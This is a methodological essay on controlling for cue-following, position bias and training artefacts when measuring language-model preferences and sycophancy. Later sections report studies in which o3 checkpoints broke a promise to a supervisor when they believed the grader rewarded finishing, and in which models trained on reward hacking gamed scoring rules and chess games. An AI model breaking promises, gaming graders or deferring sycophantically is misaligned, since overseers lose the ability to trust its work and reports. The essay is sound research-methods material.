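If teal is always at B, no model in the table favours ochre, and a researcher could mistake any of them for a model that prefers teal. Reordering the list distinguishes them, but only if the experiment uses both letter and colour cues. A model that follows the user looks the same as one that always chooses B if only the letter cue is used, and the same as one that prefers teal if only the colour cue is used.

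Averaging over the two orders can hide cue-following or make it look like a preference, depending on whether the user names a letter or a colour. Suppose a model has no preference or position bias but follows either kind of cue in 75% of runs. If the user names a letter, the model chooses teal 75% of the time in one order and 25% in the other, so the average is 50% and the model looks indifferent. If the user names teal, the model chooses it 75% of the time in both orders, which looks like a stable preference.

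If the model must reply with a single letter, it can follow "I think it is B" by copying the letter, regardless of which colour it stands for. Yao and colleagues found that merely mentioning a letter had a large effect, which suggests that such copying is common. Asking for the colour in some runs and the letter in others would test for this, because a model that only copies letters should follow the letter cue much less often when it has to write a colour name.

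## Combining the controls in one experiment

Each of the four controls changes only one feature of the prompt. A team can run them separately and add up the results correctly only if the cue has the same effect wherever the dravit appears in the list. If the cue's effect depends on the order of the list, the team has to vary both in the same experiment.

### What separate controls can miss

Suppose the team starts with the misleading prompt, in which the user praises dravits and the dravit comes first. The model chooses the dravit 90% of the time. The rate falls to 40% when the user praises molpens instead, and to 70% when the user still praises dravits but the dravit comes second. The team has run two controls, but it has not tested praise for molpens with the dravit second.

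The preference for dravits, L, is the average over all four combinations minus 0.5. If x is the missing rate, then:

L = (0.90 + 0.70 + 0.40 + x) ÷ 4 − 0.5 = x ÷ 4

| Missing rate | Effect of reversing the praise, dravit first | Effect of reversing the praise, dravit second | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 points | 70 points | 0 |
| 0.20 | 50 points | 50 points | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 50 points | 30 points | 0.10 |

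Adding up the separate controls means assuming that the middle row is correct. The three rates the team has measured fit the other two rows equally well, so the team cannot even tell from these rates whether the model has a preference.

Interactions like this occur. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, showed GPT-4 three sets of items, such as lists of countries, and asked which of the last two was closer to the first. They drew the sets at random, so over many questions GPT-4 should have chosen each of the last two about equally often. They also varied five features of the prompt in every combination, including the order of the sets, their labels and whether the question asked for the closer or the farther set.

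GPT-4 chose the first option 54% of the time when the labels were letters and 73% when they were symbols such as % and *. Replacing the letters with symbols to remove a preference for one letter would therefore have strengthened the bias towards the first option. Brucks and Toubia then took the majority answer over all 32 versions of each question, and each of the two sets won half the time. A model that always picked the first option would also produce this even split, so the result shows that the design was balanced but is little evidence of the quality of the answers.

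A cue can also change a bias in the answer format. On Huang and Zhang's moral stories, no model was biased towards "yes" or "no" by more than 6.6 percentage points without pushback from the user. When the user claimed to be certain of the opposite verdict, Claude Sonnet 4.6 shifted 26.4 points towards "no". A researcher who measured the bias without the cue and subtracted it from the cued answers would have missed most of this shift. Across ten models and nine kinds of pushback, answers shifted clearly towards "no" in 37 of the 90 combinations and towards "yes" in 9.

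### Bets between a user and a friend

Ben Natan and Tsur varied the user's opinion and the order of the answers in the same experiment. They took 100 questions from TruthfulQA, a collection built around common misconceptions, and gave each one a correct and an incorrect answer. The prompt described a bet. For example, one person says the Nile is the longest river in the world, another says it is the Amazon, and the model has to say who wins.

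In the cue-free version, the bet was between two friends of the user. Each question appeared in both orders, and the researchers ran every prompt 50 times, for a total of 10,000 answers per model. An unbiased model would choose the second friend half the time, because that friend was right in half the bets. Gemini chose the second friend 6.95 percentage points too often, and Mistral 3.11 points. Claude and GPT-4o showed no significant bias.

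The main version replaced one friend with the user. The user could be right or wrong and could come first or last, which gave four arrangements. The table shows how often each model sided with the user, in percent.

| Arrangement | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Mistral Large | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User right, friend last | 81.6 | 80.1 | 84.4 | 89.0 |
| User right, user last | 83.9 | 89.0 | 85.2 | 99.0 |
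| User wrong, friend last | 2.0 | 4.9 | 17.9 | 12.5 |
| User wrong, user last | 4.8 | 7.0 | 24.5 | 23.9 |
| Average | 43.1 | 45.3 | 53.0 | 56.1 |

An unbiased model would average 50%. GPT-4o favoured the user by 3 points and Gemini by 6. Claude and Mistral overcorrected, with Claude favouring the friend by 7 points and Mistral by 5. Claude accepted the correct answer in at least 95% of bets when the friend gave it, but in only 82 to 84% when the user did.

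All four models sided with the user more often when the user's answer came last. Ben Natan and Tsur call this constructive interference and conclude that the bias toward the user and the bias toward the last answer amplify each other. But the two biases would produce the same pattern even if neither affected the other. The researchers did not fit an interaction term, which would have tested for amplification.

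If the user's presence amplified the bias towards the last answer, that bias should be larger in the bets that include the user than in the bets between two friends. In the table, Gemini chose the last answer 5.4 points too often in the bets that include the user, and Mistral 2.8 points too often, both slightly less than in the bets between friends.

A second check is whether being placed last helps an answer equally when the user gives it and when the friend does. For Gemini, moving the correct answer to the end raised its share by 10.0 points when the user gave it and by 11.4 points when the friend did. The two effects were also close for Claude (2.3 and 2.8 points). The effect was larger for the user's answer in Mistral (8.9 and 2.1 points) and for the friend's answer in GPT-4o (0.8 and 6.6 points). Position and speaker may really interact in these two models, but all four models do not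 share the same interaction.

The significance tests overstate the precision of these figures. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary between runs, to zero, so the 50 runs of each prompt were nearly identical. The evidence therefore comes from about 100 questions instead of thousands of independent answers. Claude's increase of 2.3 points when the user was right is equivalent to a change in its answers to about two questions.

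Ben Natan and Tsur suggest that Claude and Mistral lean against the user out of "moral remorse", because in a bet, favouring the user harms the friend. They tested this by removing the bet. The user either gave an answer and asked "Am I right?", or reported a friend's answer and asked whether the friend was right. The lean against the user disappeared, and three of the four models said "yes" significantly more often to the user's answers than to the friend's. This result fits the explanation but only weakly supports it, because the new prompts also offered one answer instead of two and asked for "yes" or "no".

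These questions have correct answers, which the models could usually give. The design works just as well with invented objects, with the dravit replacing the correct answer and the molpen replacing the incorrect one. The effects would probably be larger, because models change such choices more easily.

### Solving the dravit example

The dravit team can now run all four combinations. It should also run them on the base model. Suppose the base model has no preference for dravits (L = 0), follows cues weakly (C = 0.10) and has the same position bias as the fine-tuned model (P = 0.10).

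| Prompt | Base model | Fine-tuned model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| User likes the dravit, dravit first | 0.70 | 0.90 | +0.20 |
| User likes the dravit, dravit second | 0.50 | 0.70 | +0.20 |
| User likes the molpen, dravit first | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 |
| User likes the molpen, dravit second | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 |
| Average | 0.50 | 0.55 | +0.05 |

The fine-tuned model's average is 0.55, so L = 0.05. The other quantities come from comparing halves of the table:

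C = [(0.90 + 0.70) − (0.40 + 0.20)] ÷ 4 = 0.25

P = [(0.90 + 0.40) − (0.70 + 0.20)] ÷ 4 = 0.10

interaction = (0.90 − 0.70 − 0.40 + 0.20) ÷ 4 = 0

A team that used only the first prompt would report that fine-tuning raised the rate of choosing dravits by 20 points. Only 5 of those points are a new preference. The other 15 come from stronger cue-following, which rose from 0.10 to 0.25. If the team had used only the third prompt, it would have reported a 10-point drop from the same training. Comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model removes whatever the two share, such as the position bias here, but it cannot remove a change in cue-following, so the cue controls are still necessary.

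Training often changes cue-following. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) followed 30 open models from 10 families through training. The tests used moral stories and a verdict that the researchers had written into the conversation. They measured how much more often a model dropped this verdict when the user disagreed than after a neutral remark. Between the end of pre-training and the released model, this difference typically changed by 11 percentage points, rising in some models and falling in others. In the 8-billion-parameter model Apertus, one round of fine-tuning raised it from 10 to 27 points.

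The base model's results also poorly predicted which stories would lead the released model to follow the cue. Two models trained from the same base often followed it on different stories. Researchers therefore cannot correct for cue-following by measuring it on the base model and subtracting it from the fine-tuned model's answers item by item.

Even the direction of the change depends on what researchers measure. Yao and colleagues found that models with only pre-training mostly kept their answer when a user objected without naming an alternative, while every later version dropped it more often. Huang and Cai found that most of their models already gave in to users before any later training. The fine-tuning in a typical experiment on invented objects is much less extensive than all this training, so it may change cue-following less. The team can only find out by measuring cue-following in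 both models.

### Fitting a regression

The four-cell arithmetic is enough when every pair of objects appears equally often in every cell. A logistic regression estimates the same influences in log-odds and can also handle missing answers and differences between pairs. With c and p coded as +1 and −1 as before, and m equal to 0 for the base model and 1 for the fine-tuned one, the regression is:

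log-odds of choosing the dravit = b₀ + b₁c + b₂p + b₃cp + m(d₀ + d₁c + d₂p + d₃cp) + u

The first four terms describe the base model's preference, cue-following, position bias and interaction. The terms in the bracket describe how fine-tuning changed each of them, so d₀ is the change in preference that the team wants to know. The last term, u, is a separate adjustment for each pair of objects, because the model may like one particular dravit more than another. In the notation of lme4, a package for the statistical language R, the formula is:

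`chose_dravit ~ model * cue * position + (1 + cue + position | pair)`

The part in brackets also lets the effects of cue and position differ between pairs. If the team tests several kinds of invented object, it should add a term for the kind but keep the term for each pair. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) explains that a comparison of two models becomes more precise because both answer the same questions, and that a term for the broader group alone does not capture this gain in precision.

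Log-odds are a suitable scale for measuring position bias as well as cue-following. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that position bias affected choices mainly when the two options were close in value. Subtracting the same number of percentage points from every item would therefore correct some items too much and others too little.

The choice of scale can create or remove an interaction. In the bets, the last place had almost the same effect on Gemini's choices in percentage points whether the user or the friend was right (10.0 and 11.4). In log-odds the effects are 2.50 and 0.79, because the first is a rise from 89% to 99%, which is a very large change in odds. In the dravit example, the four cells are exactly additive in probability but have a small interaction in log-odds (0.09). Their average log-odds, 0.31, convert to a preference of 58%, while averaging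 the probabilities gives 55%. Since neither scale is the true one, the team should choose one before seeing the data and report the cell rates so that readers can check the other.

### How many answers the team needs

To distinguish a rate of 0.55 from 0.50, the team needs enough answers to make chance an unlikely explanation. With a significance level of 5% and an 80% chance of detecting the preference if it exists, the usual approximation is:

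n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 ÷ 0.05² = 784

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% level and the 80% chance, 0.25 is the variance of a fair coin flip, and 0.05 is the difference to detect. The total comes to 196 answers in each of the four cells. In the balanced design, detecting an interaction of 0.05 takes about as many answers as detecting a preference of 0.05. Comparing two models takes more, because both rates are uncertain. To distinguish a rate of 0.55 in one model from 0.50 in the other, the team needs about 1,560 independent answers from each.

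The word "independent" matters because repeated answers about the same pair tend to agree. If the team collects k answers per pair and the correlation between them is r, it needs 1 + (k − 1)r times as many answers. Suppose r is 0.2:

| Answers per pair | Multiplier | Total answers | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 784 | 784 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 1,254 | 314 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 3,763 | 188 |

New pairs are therefore more useful than repeats, and invented objects are easy to make. However, 314 pairs that all use the words "dravit" and "molpen" still test only one pair of names. A team that wants to draw conclusions about invented objects in general also needs several sets of names.

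The loss of precision can be severe. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the standard error on one reading test rose from 0.44 to 1.34 after accounting for questions that shared a passage. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect a model's judgments, had 8,387 scores but estimated its effective sample size at 870. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) recommends reporting both the number of groups and the correlation within them, which lets readers calculate the effective sample size themselves.

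Setting the temperature to zero would make a slight preference look absolute, so it does not solve the problem. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise. When a model gives its answer in the first word and the provider reveals the probabilities, the team can use those instead of repeated runs. It can also then split each pair's scores into a part due to content and a part due to order.

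### Claiming that there is no effect

If the controlled experiment finds no significant preference, the team still cannot conclude that there is none. If the model chose the dravit in 52% of 400 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval would run from 47% to 57%, which includes both 50% and the 55% that the team was looking for. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, describes inferring no effect from a nonsignificant result as a common mistake and recommends an equivalence test instead.

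An equivalence test starts with the smallest effect that would matter. No statistical procedure can prove that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, so the aim is to show that it is too small to be of interest. In medicine, researchers can set this margin by asking patients. On a 100 mm scale of back pain, for example, patients begin to feel slightly better after a change of roughly 9 mm. There is no such standard for invented objects, so the team has to choose and justify a margin before seeing the results, because a margin chosen afterwards can make almost any effect look negligible.

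The team then runs two one-sided tests. With a margin of 5 points, one checks whether the data rule out a rate of 55% or more, and the other checks whether they rule out a rate of 45% or less. If both succeed at the 5% level, the team can say that any preference is smaller than 5 points. This is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 45% and 55%.

| Result | 90% interval | Significantly different from 50%? | Equivalent to 50% within 5 points? |
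|---|---|---|---|
| 52% of 400 answers | 47.9 to 56.1% | No | No |
| 51% of 2,000 answers | 49.2 to 52.8% | No | Yes |
| 51% of 10,000 answers | 50.2 to 51.8% | Yes | Yes |

The first experiment is inconclusive. The third detects a real preference, but it is smaller than the team had decided would matter. If the true rate is 50%, the team needs about 860 independent answers for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 5 points. Halving that margin would require about four times as many answers.

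By the same reasoning, a nonsignificant cue effect does not show that the model ignores cues, and a nonsignificant interaction is no reason to go back to running the controls separately.

### A minimal design

A choice between two invented objects needs at least six conditions to cover cue removal, cue reversal and object order. The user praises the target, praises the other object or gives no opinion, and each version appears with the target first and with the target second. The no-opinion conditions are needed because a cue may shift choices more in one direction than in the other.

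The base and fine-tuned models each answer every pair once in each cell, each time in a new conversation and at their ordinary temperature. The wording and position of the reply instruction stay the same, because Gupta and colleagues found that moving one such instruction had opposite effects on two models. If the prompt labels the options, the labels need to be balanced too.

About 370 pairs would then give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point change in preference, assuming that answers about the same pair correlate at 0.2 and that the two models' preferences across pairs correlate at 0.5. With 400 pairs, the experiment takes 400 × 6 × 2 = 4,800 short answers. A team that also wants to know whether the model treats praise as evidence can add an openly random cue, such as the coin flip. Having the cue name each object in each order adds four cells and 3,200 answers.

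### When a result survives

The controls lead to a verdict on an earlier claim, for example that fine-tuning made a model choose dravits 20 points more often. The team first fixes a margin, the smallest effect that would matter, well below the size of the original effect. It then compares the effect before and after the control and takes the first of these verdicts that fits:

| Verdict | Rule |
|---|---|
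| Untested | Nobody has run the control. |
| Fails | An equivalence test shows that what remains is smaller than the margin, or the effect has clearly reversed. |
| Survives | A clear effect remains in the same direction, and any loss is smaller than the margin. |
| Shrinks | A clear effect remains in the same direction, but it is clearly smaller than before. |

In the dravit example, the claimed effect of fine-tuning falls from 20 points to 5. With a margin of 2 points and enough answers to distinguish 5 from zero, the claim holds, but only for the smaller effect. If the remaining effect had been 0.5 points, with a 90% interval from −1 to 2, the claim would have failed.

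If a team has run the control but the intervals are too wide for any of the rules to apply, there is no verdict, and the result can be called "unresolved", Huang and Zhang's term. Many published experiments give no intervals for the comparison, so a verdict on them has to rest on the published averages and is less certain.

The verdict should use the average over answer orders, because the order can change the result in a close case. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) measured how often a fine-tuned model chose an "unknown" option instead of answering questions about social groups. The model chose that option 92.6% of the time when it came first and about 95.3% when it came second or third. With a pass mark of 94%, the model would have failed in the first order and passed in the other two.

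Each verdict also applies to only one control. For example, a preference for dravits may persist when the order changes but shrink when the user praises molpens, and the experiment may not have tested it with a coin flip. A single overall verdict would hide which explanations the experiment has ruled out.

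## Which fine-tuning results survive

A team can reverse the training as well as the prompt. To test the effect of fine-tuning on dravits, the team trains one copy of the model to prefer dravits and another to prefer molpens, using the same prompts with the answers swapped. These two copies are opposed training arms.

Suppose the base model chooses dravits 50% of the time, a copy trained towards dravits chooses them 70% of the time, and a copy trained towards molpens chooses them 60% of the time. The second copy moved against its own training, so something that the copies share must have raised both rates, perhaps the number of prompts about dravits. The midpoint between the copies is 65%, so the shared shift is 15 points. Half the difference between them is 5 points, and only this part of the first copy's 20-point rise depends on which object the training favoured.

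### What a model believes its grader rewards

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues used opposed arms to study reward-seeking, which they define as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers, for example during reinforcement learning, where training strengthens whatever scores well. When the grader rewards helpful answers, seeking reward and trying to help the user lead to the same behaviour, so Højmark and colleagues had to separate the two.

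They did this by fine-tuning each model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, written as though some fact were true, to change what the model believed. Most of these facts concerned three choices of Python style that have no correct answer, such as whether to build a list with a compact expression called a comprehension or with an explicit loop. The documents covered only what people or graders prefer, and never showed a model following the preference, because the trained model might then have simply imitated that behavior.

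In early experiments, each set of documents described the preference of a single authority, and the results were misleading. The researchers had trained three test models, each to please a different known authority (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). The documents shifted the test models' code by about the same amount whichever authority's preference was described. For example, the model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned of a fictional EU law requiring comprehensions, reasoned that the leadership would want to comply, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model that tries to please only users could follow the grader's preference because it assumes that users share it.

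The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other. In one arm, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the other arm, the preferences are swapped. The researchers matched the documents for each authority in number (about 4,600) and in length. If B is the base model's rate of using comprehensions, S is the shift that both sets of documents cause, and G is the extra pull of the grader, then under a simple additive rule:

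rate when the grader prefers comprehensions = B + S + G

rate when the grader prefers loops = B + S − G

Subtracting one rate from the other cancels both the model's original taste and the shared shift, leaving 2G. For the coding styles, the researchers subtracted log-odds instead of rates because some rates were close to 0% or 100%.

The same design produced their most striking result, which is about honesty rather than style. A model has to finish a coding task, but it can get the access it needs only by promising a supervisor never to use the tool that the task requires. The researchers tested two checkpoints, or saved versions, of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke its promise after training on the documents.

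| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Midpoint | Half the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 32% | 8 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 48% | 39 points |

At the early checkpoint, both arms broke the promise much less often than the model had before training on any documents. The researchers suspect that the documents made honesty more prominent in general. A team that had trained only the first arm, which taught the model that its grader rewards finishing the task, would have seen promise-breaking fall and might have concluded that this belief makes the model more honest. Comparison with the opposite arm shows that the belief pushes the model towards breaking promises, and that the general effect of the documents hides this.

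Results from a single arm would also have been misleading at the late checkpoint. The 87% rate is close to the rate before document training, so a reader who saw only that arm could conclude that the belief had no effect. The drop to 9% in the other arm shows how much the model's behaviour depends on the belief.

The shared shift cancels only if it is the same in both arms. Documents about a grader that rewards honesty might be more persuasive than documents about leaders who demand it, and that difference would remain in the result. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that it cannot explain a change between checkpoints, since both received the same documents. This is a good argument if the documents were equally convincing to both checkpoints. When asked to rate the documents' realism, the late checkpoint gave slightly lower scores for all the authorities, which is weak evidence that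 its beliefs had not shifted towards the grader.

### What comparisons without a grader add

To test whether the late checkpoint had just become more responsive to any authority, the researchers ran the coding-style experiments with every pair of four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law). Three styles, six pairs and two directions required 36 fine-tuned models for each checkpoint.

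Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late checkpoints, whether the grader was opposed by users, leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of growth was 1.000 in all three cases. The gaps between the other three authorities stayed small and changed comparatively little, although the estimated probability that the gap between users and EU law grew was 0.98.

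These comparisons make a general increase in obedience less likely, but they do not rule out that the late checkpoint learned the documents better. Each gap is the difference between how strongly the model follows two authorities. Suppose the early checkpoint already favoured the grader over users by 1 in log-odds, and users over leadership by 0.1. If the late checkpoint responded twice as strongly to every document, the gaps would become 2 and 0.2. The first gap would rise by 1 while the second rose by only 0.1 and seemed flat, although nothing specific to graders had changed.

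The researchers checked this explanation separately. All the checkpoints could accurately answer direct questions about the documents. When the researchers kept only the answers whose written reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, the grader's gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997. But this check rests on few answers, because at most 1.1% of the early checkpoint's answers passed the filter in each of the ten tests added to the original four.

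The same method detected a change after a different kind of training. Another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained two models with rewards they could earn by cheating on coding tests. In gpt-oss-120b, this training raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points on the choice between comprehensions and loops. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Both increases are measured against the same model before the reward-hacking training, so they exclude any lean towards the grader that the model already had.

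The claim that the late checkpoint's promises depend on its beliefs about the grader survives the reversal, and random variation between fine-tunes is very unlikely to explain a 78-point gap. Each rate comes from a single fine-tuned model, but when the researchers repeated one coding-style setting five times, the results stayed within 6 points of each other. The five sets of documents overlapped heavily, so fully independent repeats would probably vary more, and the early checkpoint's 16-point gap is less secure. The increase in the grader's influence on coding style survives the comparisons without a grader. The honesty experiment paired the grader only with leadership, so it has no such control for the broken promises.

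### Training models to take or avoid risks

Researchers can also create opposed arms by flipping the answers in a dataset, as Betley and colleagues did in their risk experiment. They claimed that a fine-tuned model can describe a tendency that its training only demonstrated. The training questions avoided words such as "risk" and "chance". After training, they asked the models about their attitude to risk in seven ways, including by asking for one-word answers and ratings from 0 to 100.

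The copy of GPT-4o trained on risky choices, when asked to describe its attitude in one word, answered "bold" 54% of the time, "aggressive" 23% and "reckless" 20%. The copy trained on safe choices always answered "cautious", while GPT-4o without the training gave that answer 29% of the time. Both copies were trained on the same 500 questions, so the questions' topics and wording can't explain why their answers differ.

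Training two copies of a model towards opposite choices also helps with less direct questions. One prompt said that risk-seeking agents answer in German and risk-averse agents in French, and then asked what photosynthesis is. A model may already prefer one of these languages, but both copies would share that preference, so it would not explain a difference between them. The researchers found that, across their questions, the copy trained on risky choices consistently came out as more risk-seeking than the other.

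Training two copies of a model on opposite answers does not remove every effect of option order. If the riskier option had always been B in the training questions, one copy would have learned to choose B and the other to choose A. The copies would then differ in which letter they favour as well as in their attitudes to risk, much as Kirin's evaluator came to favour whichever reply came first. In the training examples printed in the paper, the riskier option is sometimes A and sometimes B. More importantly, a habit of choosing B cannot lead a copy to answer "bold" when a question has no lettered options, so the claim survives on those questions however the training questions were arranged.

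The results on the multiple-choice questions about risk are less clear. The paper's main text reports testing every order of the answers in a separate experiment, in which models learned a word game, but does not report doing so for the risk questions. If models favored answers in certain positions, that could change the size of the difference on the risk questions, but it would not threaten the main claim.

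A bigger problem is that the fine-tuning also changed how the models described other people. When asked how risk-seeking "my friend Lucy" is, the models gave answers that leaned in the trained direction, though less strongly than their answers about themselves. Part of the effect was therefore a general change in how the models talked about risk, not knowledge of their own behaviour.

The researchers reduced this problem by adding training questions about six other people, with the answers the original GPT-4o would give. The lean in answers about other people almost disappeared, even for people not in the training data, while the models' descriptions of themselves changed little. The comparison with other people weakens the claim that the models are describing themselves, but most of it holds with the additional training. A team that trains a model to prefer dravits could run the same check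 by asking which object the user's friend would prefer.

### Rewards, or whatever the criteria mention

In 2025, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 and three other models on 1,073 examples of harmless reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way that misses the purpose of the task. In each example, a user makes a request and explains how they will score the response, and the assistant exploits the scoring method. For instance, a user might ask for an email and say they will count its polite phrases, and the assistant writes a poor email full of them.

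Models trained on examples of reward hacking were better than untrained ones at exploiting new scoring rules. They also preferred graders who knew less about the subject, and wrote scoring rules that gave themselves high marks. On all but two of the tests, they scored above both the original models and control models trained on examples without reward hacking. The researchers needed the control models because any fine-tuning on short tasks might change a model's behaviour. For example, when they explicitly told the models to hack a chess game, the success rate fell from 27% to 8% after training on reward hacking. The control model had a similar problem, so the fall probably came from training on single-turn examples.

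A critic objected that the training examples do not show which rule the models learned. Whenever the user mentioned polite phrases, the user was also going to reward them. The models might have learned to seek high scores, or just to do whatever the scoring criteria mention. In the terms of the dravit experiment, the mention is a cue that always points the same way as the reward. Criteria that penalise the behaviour would separate the two:

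| Scoring rule in the prompt | Model that seeks a high score | Model that does whatever the rule mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards polite phrases | Uses them | Uses them |
| Penalises polite phrases | Avoids them | Uses them |

The critic proposed adding a matching "avoid" example for every "include" example in the training data. If the model still reward hacked after training on this balanced set, the behavior could not be explained by a habit of doing whatever the prompt mentions.

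The researchers agreed that their data were ambiguous, but their models handled scoring rules less well when the rules penalised a behaviour. On some questions, the trained models were worse than the original ones at avoiding the penalised behaviour, although this depended heavily on the wording. This result is expected if the models had learned to do whatever behaviour a rule mentioned, because a model that had only learned to seek high scores should have become better at avoiding penalties.

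The researchers gave no rates with this reply, so it is unclear whether the claim that the training taught a general pursuit of high scores holds when the criteria are reversed. The objection applies to some results more than others. A habit of repeating whatever the criteria mention would explain why a model uses a key phrase, but it does not readily explain why the trained model preferred less knowledgeable graders or tried to hack 94% of its chess games, even without a prompt telling it to.

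### Does post-training create agreement with users?

Post-training turns a pre-trained model into a chat assistant. It usually starts with examples of good answers, and often continues with training on which of two answers people prefer. Many researchers think this preference training causes sycophancy, since people may prefer answers that agree with them. To test this, they need to compare the assistant with the pre-trained model.

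The early results on opinion questions conflict. In 2022, Perez and colleagues introduced tests in which users state their views before asking about politics, philosophy or language-processing research. According to Yao and colleagues, the large pre-trained models in that study already tended to agree with users, and preference training neither increased this tendency nor removed it. In 2023, the blogger nostalgebraist ran the questions about language-processing research on OpenAI's base models and found little or no tendency to agree with users. Only OpenAI's later instruction-tuned models clearly did so.

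*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM models on all three sets of opinion questions. The 8-billion-parameter model repeated the user's opinion 26.0% more often after instruction tuning. Agreement also increased with model size, by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters and by a further 10.0% from 62 to 540 billion.

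The effect of instruction tuning on PaLM survives the cue-free baseline. Without the user's opinion in the prompt, the models had no particular preference for the answers that would have matched it. Their agreement with users therefore came from the stated opinion, not from a view they happened to share.

A low rate of agreement in a base model is harder to interpret, because the model may be ignoring the user's opinion or failing to work out which answer matches it. Wei and colleagues suggest that larger models may agree more because they are better at matching opinions to answers. A researcher could check by asking the model which option the user would choose. If it cannot identify that option, researchers cannot infer from its low agreement that it ignores the user's opinion.

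Post-training can also raise agreement with the user's opinion by strengthening all of the model's preferences, without giving that opinion more weight relative to other influences. Suppose a base model is equally likely to give either of two answers, and adding the user's opinion raises the log-odds of the matching answer from 0 to 1. The model will then agree in 73% of its sampled answers. If post-training triples the strength of every preference, the log-odds become 3 and agreement rises to 95%. Recording only the most likely answer would avoid this problem, but it would show 100% agreement in both cases and hide how weak the original preference was.

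Yao and colleagues could examine such changes because they measured probabilities in 13 versions of models from five families, ranging from the base model to the public release. They used questions with correct answers, so their results do not settle the disagreement about opinions. But their controls were unusually complete. They used the cue-free question, the bare mention and the randomly drawn wrong option, and they also rotated the answers so that the correct one appeared at each letter equally often.

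Most of the deference to a claim in the prompt was there before post-training. The researchers compared pairs of suggestions, such as a claim from a professor and one from a stranger who is almost always wrong, and checked which moved each model further. They used ten such pairs on four sets of questions, comparing five released models with the four base models they came from (two share a base). In 196 of 200 cases, the same suggestion had the larger effect on the released model and its base. Post-training strengthened the response to suggestions several-fold in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in the Llama 3.1 family.

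The released models nevertheless changed their answers less often than the base models. Post-training had made the lead of a model's own answer 2 to 20 times larger, so the same suggestion was less likely to change that answer. A researcher who counted only changed answers would conclude that post-training had made the models less sycophantic.

Post-trained models followed a plain "I think the answer is" suggestion on 12 to 52% of questions when it appeared at the start, and on 61 to 100% when it came as a reply to the model's answer. OLMo-2 gave up even its firmest answers every time, which is hard to explain as reasonable updating because its response didn't depend on how firmly it held the answer. Qwen2.5, however, kept most of its firmest answers.

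As Yao and colleagues found, base models generally resisted bare objections, but some did not resist a named alternative. Llama 3.1's base model switched to the alternative about half the time, regardless of how firmly it had held its first answer. The researchers also ran the models with and without the chat format and concluded that the format did not cause the overall pattern.

Preference training did not always make models more likely to change their answers after a bare objection. In Tülu-3, a family built on Llama 3.1, the version trained only on example answers did so most often, and preference training then reduced the rate. In OLMo-2, the rate rose at every training stage.

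The base models already deferred to suggestions in the prompt, so post-training did not create this tendency, though it strengthened it in some model families. The claim that post-training makes models give in when a user objects to their answer still holds for the models the researchers could compare. Both findings concern factual questions. For opinions, the result still seems to depend on the developer's models and training methods.

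### Ignoring the cue or rejecting it

Researchers who train a model to be less sycophantic want it to ignore the user's opinion when the opinion carries no information. But the model might instead learn to choose the opposite answer, which is a false success because the user's opinion still determines the choice.

Suppose a model chooses the dravit 65% of the time when the user gives no opinion. If it ignores the user's opinion, it will still choose the dravit 65% of the time, whichever object the user praises. A model that rejects the user's opinion might choose the dravit 40% of the time when the user praises dravits and 90% when the user praises molpens. The reversal formula gives this model a cue effect of −25 points, the same size as the original cue-follower's but in the opposite direction.

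A test in which the user always praises molpens would show only the 90%, and the team might report that the model had learned to stand by its preference for dravits. With correct answers, the same mistake occurs if the user is always wrong:

| Model | Accuracy when the user is right | Accuracy when the user is wrong | Accuracy when the user is right half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the user | 100% | 0% | 50% |
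| Ignores the user | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Rejects the user's answer | 0% | 100% | 50% |

An average can hide a model's tendency to reject the user's view, even when the experiment includes cues for both answers. If a model always follows the user on politics and always rejects the user's view on philosophy, and the test has equal numbers of both questions, it will agree half the time overall, as would a model that ignores users. Researchers have to calculate the cue effect for each kind of question, and ideally for each item.

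Rejection does occur in practice, as when Bhalla and Gligorić's worked examples moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further against the user.

### Randomised opinions in training data

Wei and colleagues designed their training data so that a model could not succeed by always agreeing or always disagreeing with the user. They turned labelled examples from 17 public datasets into true or false claims, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses positive sentiment. The user, an invented professor, then agreed or disagreed with the claim, independently of whether it was true. A model that always sided with the professor, or always took the other side, would therefore be wrong on about half the examples.

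This only works if the model knows which claims are true. If it doesn't, the correct answers will seem to agree or disagree with the professor at random, and the model may learn to answer at random too. The researchers asked each model about 100,000 claims without the professor's opinion and removed the claims it got wrong. The 62-billion-parameter model later reached almost perfect accuracy on a separate test when trained on the filtered claims, but behaved unpredictably when trained on the unfiltered ones. A team cannot filter questions about dravits and molpens this way, because they have no correct answers.

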